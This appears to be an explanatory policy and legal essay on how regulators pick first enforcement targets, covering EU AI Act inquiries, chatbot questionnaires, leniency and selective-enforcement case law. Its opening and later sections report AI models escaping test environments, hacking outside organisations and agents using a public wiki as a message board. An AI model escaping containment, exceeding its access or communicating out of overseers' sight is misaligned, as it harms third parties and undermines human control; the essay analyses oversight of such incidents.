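In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 31 July Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. The two announcements came only days apart, according to Young's *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure* (2026). By 1 August the European Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

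Regnier's tone hardened on 11 September, when he told reporters that it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. But the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that she named no companies. The Commission did not identify the two until December, when a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies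 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this statement and adds that formal proceedings might follow.

On 6 December 2026 the evidence stood like this:

| Claim | Who has said so |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic received information requests and replied | The Commission |
| Requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring | The Commission |
| Both companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient | Euronews |
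| The office asked whether the break-ins affected organisations in the EU | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Formal proceedings could open in December or January | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |

"Investigating" is accurate only in a loose sense, because the Commission had opened no proceedings that could lead to a fine. The AI Act therefore still had no first enforcement target.

Borak's August report mentions hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but the later accounts don't mention Meta. Meta may have been among the unnamed recipients, its incident may have been less serious, or the office may not have reached it yet. If the Commission opens cases against the other two, their lawyers will first ask why Meta was left out. A short public explanation would take the office little effort.

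### Does the Act cover a failed test?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a company puts a model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. But Bloomberg's sources said the Act could cover the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission could make three replies based on the Act's wording. One is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that gets out of a test meant to be sealed doesn't fit that definition well.

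Another reply, if the company was already selling the model when the test took place, is that the exemption would not protect the test because it covers only what happens before a model goes on the market.

The third reply is probably the strongest. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That word would seem to add little if everything before release were exempt. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists AI acting outside human control among the risks that the rules address. A developer could answer that the duty begins once a model is on the market and covers development only from then on, and no court has decided the point.

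Both companies announced the break-ins before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August. The duties already applied, but a developer could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended before that date. A case about testing weaknesses that continued past that date would avoid this argument.

A first case about the break-ins would therefore be a risky way to establish the Commission's authority. The office could look for a simpler case, as Italy's authority did when it fined OpenAI over an information campaign. Cornelißen describes a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it arrived, and journalists reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks before OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents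 "without undue delay". If this incident was serious enough to trigger that duty, and the exemption does not cover it, the office could build much of its case by comparing the date OpenAI learned of the incident with the date it filed the report.

### Companion chatbots

Regulators have also questioned several companies at once about companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test their chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits, use personal data and make money from users' attention. Meta owns Instagram, so the orders covered six corporate groups.

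Six weeks later Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to four companies: Character Technologies, Chai Research, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, which makes the Nomi chatbot. The companies had to explain how they protect children from sexual conversations and encouragement to self-harm. A company that did not answer risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day.

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, was the only company that both the FTC and eSafety questioned. The FTC's other choices were some of the largest technology companies, while eSafety's were small specialists. A regulator that questions several companies still has to choose them, and it can expect them to complain of being singled out, though less strongly than a lone enforcement target would.

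American states have meanwhile sued individual companies. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026.

The clearest product change came on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This was seven weeks after the FTC's orders and six days after the Australian notices. The company cited regulators' questions and news reports among its reasons. Families had also been suing it since October 2024, so the questionnaires were only part of the reason. Kentucky's lawsuit did not contribute to this change, because the state sued more than two months later.

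The timing of OpenAI's parental controls doesn't show that the FTC's orders prompted them. OpenAI released the controls in the same month as the orders, but it had announced them a week after a family sued it over a teenager's death, before the orders went out.

The two questionnaires differ in what they can lead to. The FTC sent its questionnaire under a power to study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose. One of its commissioners, Mark Meador, wrote that any enforcement should follow from later, more targeted inquiries. These studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, although a study of investments in AI developers took only a year.

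Australia's eSafety Commissioner has used companies' answers to its questions to choose which one to fine first. In February 2023 it sent notices with questions about child sexual abuse material to five companies, including Google and Twitter. In October it published a comparison of their answers, formally warned Google for generic replies and fined X (formerly Twitter) A$610,500 for failing to answer properly. Because all five companies had received a notice and the same chance to reply, X could not easily claim that it was fined for anything but its answers.

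It is harder to judge how much the 2025 notices improved the four companion products. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require such services to keep sexual material and self-harm content away from children, so a company that tightened its age checks around then could have been responding to the codes or to the notices.

Of these routes, only the state lawsuits can lead directly to a court order or a penalty for the chatbot's design. But each lawsuit covers one company, and a complaint is only an allegation. A state also starts without the comparison between companies that the FTC's orders could provide. If Character.AI argues that its safeguards were no worse than its rivals', Kentucky will have to find out about the rivals' safeguards some other way.

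### What the method gains and costs

A regulator can use a questionnaire to learn what is normal in an industry. If 25 of 30 developers limit their models' internet access during tests and five do not, the regulator knows which safeguard is feasible and which companies lack it. It can then describe the fault precisely in its first case, which should help that case influence other developers. The regulator may instead find that nearly every developer has the same fault. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported in July that the AI Office was expected to start with problems widespread among providers. A deadline for all developers makes more sense for such problems than a case against one company.

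The written answers can also help a regulator defend its choice. Critics will find it harder to claim that the choice was political, as they did over the fine on X, when companies on three continents received the same questions and the target gave one of the worst answers. But the Commission has kept both the recipients and their answers secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the process was fair. It could publish the distribution of answers without names and, when it opens a case, say where the first target's answers fell within it. The US government might still object to a case against two American companies, although it has itself acted against Anthropic.

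The Act also gives a role to a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts from outside the Commission. The panel can issue an alert about a model by simple majority, which allows the AI Office to request information or evaluate the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. If an alert led to the first case, the developer would find it harder to blame the choice on a commissioner's politics.

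The main drawback is delay. Fifteen weeks after the first letters, the AI Office had opened no proceedings. Fifteen weeks is short by the standards of European enforcement, but Ofcom opened its case over Grok within a week. A regulator facing harm on the scale of the Grok case should act on the worst product at once and question the other developers in parallel. The questionnaire suits faults in how companies test and secure their models, where a few months' wait is less likely to hurt anyone, though the wait would look like a mistake if there were another escape in the meantime.

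Reading the answers also takes staff away from cases, since thirty developers might each send hundreds of pages. Most companies describe their own safeguards favorably, and a polished reply may reflect only the skill of the company's lawyers. Reuters' tests of Grok revealed more about its safeguards than X's risk reports did, so the AI Office should evaluate a few models and compare the results with what their developers wrote.

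### Companies that report themselves

Outsiders cannot easily see what happens in a developer's internal tests, so the regulator depends on developers to find and report incidents. If it chooses its first target from the companies that did so, developers may stop looking for incidents or reporting them.

Suppose ten developers have each had a break-in during a test. Outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering any particular break-in, and the fine is €100 million, so a developer that keeps quiet expects to pay €10 million. Two developers report their break-ins, and the regulator has staff for one case. If it chooses between the two at random, each expects to pay €50 million. Reporting has raised each one's expected fine by €40 million, which gives the other eight a reason to keep quiet.

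The regulator could reduce the fine for companies that report. If that fine were below €20 million, an even chance of paying it would cost a company less than keeping quiet. The regulator could instead punish concealment more heavily, but the extra fine would have to exceed €400 million to have the same effect, and the Act does not allow a fine that large on a company with a turnover of €10 billion. It could also ask all ten developers whether they have had such a break-in, and fine any that answer falsely. To keep concealing a break-in, the eight would then have to lie in writing rather than say nothing, and employees who know the truth could report the lie through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. This would be the best use of an information request here, because companies that had already been candid would be at much less of a disadvantage.

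#### The case for leniency

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that lower penalties for those who report don't have to weaken deterrence. If a developer always pays just under €10 million when it reports a break-in, its expected cost when deciding how carefully to run its tests is almost the same as before. But the regulator now hears about all ten break-ins instead of one, and spends nothing on discovering them.

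Leniency also affects whether companies look for incidents. Anthropic announced its three break-ins days after OpenAI's disclosure. If finding an incident makes a company the first to be fined under the AI Act, the next developer has a reason not to search its records carefully. Other developers could then keep making the same mistake because they had never heard of it.

Questioning many developers first is also arguably fairer. Among companies with the same fault, the one that reports it has usually behaved best, and under responsive regulation the regulator would reserve harsher treatment for those that hid it.

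#### The limits of leniency

There is a case for rewarding developers who report serious incidents, even though developers of the most advanced models already have to report them. In principle they deserve no reward for obeying the law, but the duty is hard to enforce against a company whose incident nobody else knows about. Tax authorities face the same problem, and they commonly charge lower penalties to people who come forward.

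A more serious problem is that a report may not be meaningfully voluntary. A developer whose model has hacked another company loses little by announcing it if the victim already knows. It is also unclear who told the EU first. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials of their incidents. But the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, that the EU learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post. Even a company's frank disclosures can leave things out. In September, outside researchers published an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in May.

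Leniency for reporting an escape should also not excuse a developer from fixing its test environment, which a regulator can order without a fine. If the developer doesn't fix it, or the same kind of escape happens again, the earlier report should not protect the developer.

The American EPA has long had a written policy along these lines. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. It must normally report the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious actual harm, and violations that an inspector or outside complainant identified first.

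Competition authorities go further and often give full immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. This works because any member could report the others, so each may fear that another will confess first. An AI developer usually has no rival that could report its failed test, so the AI Office would have to rely more on the size of the discount.

Terms like the EPA's would probably distinguish better between the incidents than between OpenAI and Anthropic. A company might get a large discount on its penalty for a break-in that it found, reported promptly and fixed, but would get none for one that researchers exposed four months later. Developers can rely on such terms only if they know them before deciding whether to report. Until they know the terms, they will decide mainly by looking at what happens to the two companies that have already come forward.

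## What a firm chosen first can argue in court

A company that a regulator pursues first can argue in court that its competitors are doing the same thing. Two American car-parts makers, Moog Industries and C. E. Niehoff, tried this in the 1950s. The FTC had found both guilty of illegal price discrimination (charging competing customers different prices for the same goods) and had ordered them to stop. They asked for a delay until the FTC had ordered their competitors to stop too.

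Moog told an appeals court that it would suffer serious losses if it had to give up pricing that its rivals could still use. The court refused to delay the FTC's order. Niehoff told the FTC that an order would put it out of business, and a different appeals court ruled that the order against Niehoff would take effect only when that court chose. The U.S. Supreme Court decided both cases for the FTC in *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), 13 days after the hearing.

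The justices thought the FTC was better placed than a court to judge whether the firms formed one industry, whether a practice that looked universal was universal, and how a delay would affect competition. They added that the FTC alone was responsible for dividing its money and staff among possible cases. A court should therefore overturn the FTC's choice only for a "patent abuse of discretion", meaning an obviously unreasonable decision. A firm must also raise its objection with the agency first, which Moog had not done.

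### The same practice or the same violation

Nine years later Universal-Rundle, a maker of plumbing fixtures, came better prepared. It gave a discount of about 10 per cent on full truckloads. Some of its customers were too small to buy by the truckload and had to compete with customers who could, so the FTC found price discrimination. A month after the FTC's order, the company asked the FTC to pause it and investigate the whole industry. It produced evidence that its main competitors gave truckload discounts averaging about 18 per cent. It had less than 6 per cent of the market, while the largest competitor had 32 per cent, and it was losing money while its leading rivals made profits.

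An appeals court agreed with Universal-Rundle that the FTC was sacrificing one of the smallest firms to benefit the giants. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967). Truckload discounts were illegal only when they harmed competition between large and small customers, and Universal-Rundle had not shown that its rivals' discounts did so. Its vice-president's prediction of heavy losses was speculation. The firm had also said nothing about its competitors during the four years the case was pending.

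An AI developer penalised for its chatbot's weak safeguards could easily make the same mistake by proving only that five rival chatbots can also edit photographs of real people. As with Grok, this would not show that the rivals' safeguards were also weak. The developer would have to test those safeguards, as Reuters did, and give the results to the regulator before the decision.

The Supreme Court has said that the FTC need not wait to act against one firm, even if every competitor is proven to be breaking the same law. But the Court also said that the FTC may not "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators", and it did not define what would be arbitrary. A small developer would probably have the best chance of arguing that enforcement was arbitrary if a regulator ordered it to withdraw its only product, larger companies kept selling products with the same proven fault, and the regulator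 could not explain why it treated them differently.

Courts usually want evidence that the regulator had an unlawful reason for choosing the firm, not just evidence that other firms also broke the law. Other firms' violations don't disprove the firm's own, and if they were a complete defence, a regulator could never bring its first case in an industry where everyone was breaking the law.

### Unconstitutional selection in the United States

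In the early 1980s, hundreds of thousands of young American men failed to register for possible military service. The government prosecuted only men who had reported themselves or been reported by others, and it warned them first. David Wayte, who had written to officials that he would never register, argued that this method singled out protesters.

The Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). Under its test, a defendant has to prove two things:

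- Discriminatory effect. The government treated the defendant worse than other people in a similar position.
- Discriminatory purpose. The government chose its policy at least partly because of its effect on a particular group, and not merely in spite of that effect.

Wayte proved neither discriminatory effect nor discriminatory purpose. The government had treated all the men reported for not registering for the draft alike, whether or not they had protested, and knowing that many would be protesters did not prove that it wanted to prosecute protesters. The justices observed that the men had in effect selected themselves by refusing to register after a warning. An American regulator could make a similar argument about an AI developer that reported its own break-in, so choosing that developer first may be constitutional even if it discourages reporting.

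The Court also said that judges should hesitate to second-guess these choices because they are poorly placed to assess the strength of a case, its value in deterring others or its place in the government's priorities. A regulator therefore relies on reasons the Court has recognised as legitimate when it picks the company with the leaked memo because the case against it is strongest, or a famous company because others will notice.

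*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made such claims even harder. Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles argued that federal prosecutors had chosen them because of their race, and asked to see the prosecutors' files. Their evidence was a list of 24 crack cases that a public defender's office had closed in 1991, and every defendant on it was black. The Court refused the request because the list did not identify anyone of another race whom the prosecutors could have charged but did not. A defendant needs some evidence of that kind before a court will make the government hand over its files.

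A firm may struggle to show that it was singled out, because the best evidence about the cases a regulator left alone is often in the regulator's files. An AI developer can test its competitors' products for visible faults, which gives it an advantage over the defendants in *Armstrong*. It loses that advantage if the fault lies in a competitor's internal tests.

The classic successful claim is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 others, and the Supreme Court found no explanation except hostility to the applicants' race. AI regulators will seldom have numbers like these, because they may have only a dozen developers to compare.

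A company can also claim that officials singled it out for no rational reason, even if it belongs to no particular group. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner bring such a claim after her village demanded a 33-foot strip of land in return for a water connection, when it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. But in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court explained that such claims fit badly with enforcement that depends on discretion. It gave the example of a police officer on a busy road where most drivers are speeding. The officer can stop only some of them, and a driver who gets a ticket cannot complain merely because others were not stopped.

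#### Retaliation for speech

A company has a better chance if it can show that officials acted because of something it said. The First Amendment protects criticism of the government, so officials may not punish a company for that criticism, even by using a power they could lawfully use for another reason.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the claim rested partly on a regulator's choice of whom to pursue. The gun group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had found violations across a market for insurance sold through membership organisations. She allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she was less interested in violations elsewhere as long as Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment, even though some of the insurance was illegal.

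A real violation still helps the regulator, which can answer that it would have acted whatever the company had said. In criminal cases, the Supreme Court went further in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), requiring a person who claims a prosecution was retaliatory to show that there was no probable cause, meaning no reasonable grounds for the charge. Regulators may not always get that protection in civil cases. But an AI company with a proven violation will struggle to show retaliation unless it has direct evidence of the regulator's motive or can point to a competitor that did the same thing, kept quiet and faced no case.

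### Equal treatment in the European Union

European judges also let authorities choose their cases. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), a former BMW dealer challenged the European Commission's refusal to pursue its competition complaint against the carmaker. The court that is now the EU's General Court held that the Commission may give cases different priorities and decline some, but must still examine the facts carefully and explain its refusal.

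A company that has broken EU law gains little by arguing that another offender went unpunished. In *Ahlström and Others v Commission* (1993), a case about a wood pulp cartel, the Court of Justice held that a firm cannot escape a penalty altogether on the ground that the Commission has not fined another trader, when that trader's situation is not before the court. This follows from a broader rule that nobody can rely on an unlawful act committed in someone else's favour.

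Within a single case, however, EU law requires the Commission to treat comparable situations alike unless it has an objective reason for treating them differently. When the Commission fined companies for a cartel among buyers of raw tobacco in Spain, it also had to decide which parent companies were liable. It required evidence that some parents had actually influenced their subsidiaries, but held another parent liable without such evidence. In *Alliance One International v Commission*, the General Court annulled the decision against that parent, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2012.

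The company won because the Commission had applied two standards to members of the same cartel. A comparison with a company in a separate case is much weaker, because the facts differ and the Commission may change its fining policy over time. A drawback of parallel cases is therefore that each company could search the decisions against the others for signs of softer treatment.

The first company fined under a new law can also demand fuller reasons than later companies can. In *Papiers peints v Commission* (1975), a case about Belgian wallpaper makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may give brief reasons for a decision in line with earlier ones but must give a fuller account when it goes appreciably further. In its first decision under the AI Act, the Commission will have no earlier decisions under that law to justify brief reasons. It must justify the finding and the penalty,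 but it is not clear that this duty also requires it to explain why it pursued this company before the others.

If a company thinks officials were punishing it for its opinions, the nearest European claim is misuse of powers, which means using a legal power for a purpose other than its proper one. The company needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence, and these claims rarely succeed. X's parent company did not allege unequal treatment in its challenge to the Commission's fine.

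### Equal treatment in Britain

When a regulator enforces the law unequally, British judges mainly ask whether it acted rationally. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte Mead*, reported in 1993, taxpayers facing prosecution complained that the tax authority had not prosecuted others in much the same position. The court accepted that the authority could prosecute some tax evaders as a deterrent and settle with the rest for money, provided it considered each case fairly.

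The leading modern case is *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2018. Several tobacco companies and retailers had settled a price-fixing case and agreed to pay penalties. Officials had mistakenly assured one of them that it would benefit if other companies won their appeals. When others won, the authority repaid that company's penalty. Gallaher and Somerfield, which had settled without such an assurance, asked for the same treatment.

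The companies that had received no promise from the authority lost their case. The judges held that equal treatment is not a separate rule of British administrative law, although a regulator that treats similar companies differently without a good reason may be acting irrationally. Here the authority had a reason, because it had made a promise to one company and not to the others, and it did not have to repeat an expensive mistake.

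Ofcom must also by law have regard to the principle that regulation should be transparent, consistent and targeted only where action is needed. X could cite that duty if Ofcom fined it over Grok and ignored a social network with the same fault. Ofcom could reply that consistency and targeting conflict when it cannot pursue everyone. A company would have a better chance if Ofcom had departed without explanation from its own published policy on how it chooses cases.

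### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. By contrast, the government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes both events, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order issued that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

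The government gave one developer an order and the other a request. To decide whether this was unequal treatment, a judge would need to know whether the models were equally dangerous and whether the government had first asked Anthropic to hold back voluntarily. Outsiders cannot easily find this out. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing new models.

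Anthropic was already suing the government over a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which is a natural reason to suspect punishment. The government also let the models return within three weeks and sought limits on a competitor's model, which is consistent with a security concern about powerful models in general. None of this proves much about the government's motive.

A lawsuit would have been of limited use. Nineteen days is enough for an emergency hearing but not for a full trial. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a company has to rely mainly on constitutional claims.

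### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has a much fuller record, though it wasn't ordinary regulatory enforcement either, since nobody accused Anthropic of breaking a rule that its competitors were also breaking. The Pentagon was choosing a supplier and protecting its own computer systems, and courts give the government more freedom in both roles than they give a regulator. But two courts had to decide whether officials had made a legitimate choice or were punishing a critic, and a firm that a regulator targets first may ask a court to decide the same thing.

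The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons could select and attack targets by themselves. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

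On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March, so the dispute went to two courts.

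#### The two sides' reasons

The Pentagon mainly argued that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military conducts lawful operations. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found substance in the Pentagon's concerns. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled its leaders proposing that the Pentagon call them in real time when it needed an exception. The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to alter a future version of Claude in ways that would be hard to detect.

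*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records Anthropic's reasons. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, offered to help it move to another supplier, and confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the disputed operation. The company also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see into, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

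#### Two courts, two answers

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | That of an "adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Whether Anthropic was such a risk | No | Yes |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair hearing | No, because it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because it had prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
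| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stood, by two votes to one |

The laws' different wording explains part of the disagreement, but not why the courts saw the Pentagon's motive differently, since both were looking at the same few days in February.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority relied on timing to conclude that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term caused the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still hired it. When Amodei published a long article in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only when the company refused the term. The majority therefore gave little weight to Hegseth's complaints about the company's "sanctimonious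 rhetoric".

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, instead compared how the Pentagon treated Anthropic before and after their quarrel became public. Anthropic's restrictions had already been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a high security clearance and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern. Michael's own memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

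Timing alone cannot show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because the final refusal and the most prominent criticism were the same statement. The government's best evidence is the ultimatum, in which Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei published that statement and tied the threat to the contract term. Newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then. Anthropic's best evidence is the memo. Both explanations may be partly right. The refusal could explain why the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude, and the criticism could explain why the government went much further.

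The courts also divided the burden of proof differently. Under the test used in California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the designation. This difference can decide a case when the evidence of motive is mixed.

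#### Signs of punishment

Much of Lin's reasoning concerned things a regulator can control. The measures went far beyond the stated risk. The president's order covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

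Officials also acted as if they did not believe their own explanation. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat to national security, he had considered a law that would have treated the company as essential to it. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Michael finished the four-page memo justifying the designation on the first working day after Hegseth had publicly ordered it. Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude mid-operation, a claim the government later stopped defending. Anthropic could have corrected that claim in advance if anyone had asked. A hearing can therefore prevent factual errors, whatever effect it has on compliance.

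The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. A company alleging selective enforcement usually has to find such evidence about its competitors itself. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same objections. The Pentagon could therefore still argue that Anthropic was not in the same position as its rivals, if the relevant comparison is willingness to accept the contract term.

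Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She reasoned that an example works by deterring others, here presumably AI companies and defence contractors, so the government was using its power to govern rather than acting as a customer. It therefore could not rely on the looser free-speech rules that apply when it manages its own contractors.

A regulator can still lawfully bring some cases to make an example of a company. In *Wayte*, the Supreme Court accepted deterrence as a legitimate reason for choosing a defendant, and a regulator may pursue one chatbot company so that others will improve their filters. But Lin found that the Pentagon wanted to deter constitutionally protected criticism of the government.

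#### The request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit because she thought the law did not authorise the designation. She did not reach the question of free speech, so only two appeals judges have ruled on the Pentagon's motive. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

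On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

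On 20 November the request was still undecided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains valid unless the full court takes the case and rules for Anthropic, or the Supreme Court steps in. The California court's decision about the other designation doesn't change that.

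An AI regulator with an ordinary case would get less deference than the Pentagon, but it could point to a violation of a rule that applies to everyone. If its evidence is good, a few hostile remarks by officials probably won't defeat its case. But the remarks would still give the company's lawyers a reason to demand internal emails and question officials about their motives, which could occupy much of a small agency's staff for months.

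## Ranking three developers by published criteria

Courts mostly let a regulator choose its first target if it can give a rational reason. Several regulators publish the factors they consider before opening a case, and an AI regulator could borrow them. To rank companies by these factors, it would have to estimate a few numbers and combine them.

Even regulators with hundreds of staff have to be very selective. Britain's Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services, according to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026). The CNIL, France's data-protection authority, received 20,150 complaints in 2025 and carried out 323 investigations, according to its *Annual report* (2026).

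### What four regulators count

Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024) has the most complete list of criteria. Ofcom considers how serious the harm is, whether children are at risk, whether the breach looks intentional or flagrant, and whether the company has a poor record. It also considers whether a case would deter others or clarify the law, and how many staff, especially specialists, the case would need.

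Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a similar list in its 2018 *Regulatory Action Policy*, which treats a company's history as an aggravating factor and counts the value of testing a disputed point of law. The policy does not list the ICO's own costs, but the law firm Wedlake Bell reports in *ICO publishes Regulatory Action Policy and guidance* that the office weighs resources and the likelihood of success when it sets priorities. The ICO's draft replacement, *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance* (2025), does list resources, along with the interests of companies that work hard to comply. The ICO consulted on the draft until January 2026 but gave no date for the final version, according to A&O Shearman's *The ICO publishes its regulatory approach*.

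The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law, revises its priorities every year. One factor in its *2026–27 Compliance and Enforcement Policy and Priorities* (2026) is whether the conduct is by a large trader, partly because large traders can influence what others do. The factors do not include past conduct, although a company that repeats a violation after an informal settlement is unlikely to get another.

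The CNIL mainly chooses which subjects to inspect. Under its *Charte des contrôles* (2020), it picks and announces a few themes each year that affect many people's privacy. It also responds to complaints and news, and goes back to organisations it has already sanctioned. Companies can therefore learn which practices the CNIL will look at, but not how it chooses between companies in the same industry.

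| | Ofcom | ICO | ACCC | CNIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly the number of people affected |
| Past conduct | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Follow-up checks |
| Deterring others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Unclear law | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially new provisions | Not listed |
| Regulator's own costs | Yes | In the 2025 draft | Not listed | Not listed |
| Reasons for not acting | Normally given to the company, rarely published | Complainants learn the outcome | Publishes the kinds of case it is unlikely to take | Complainants learn the outcome |

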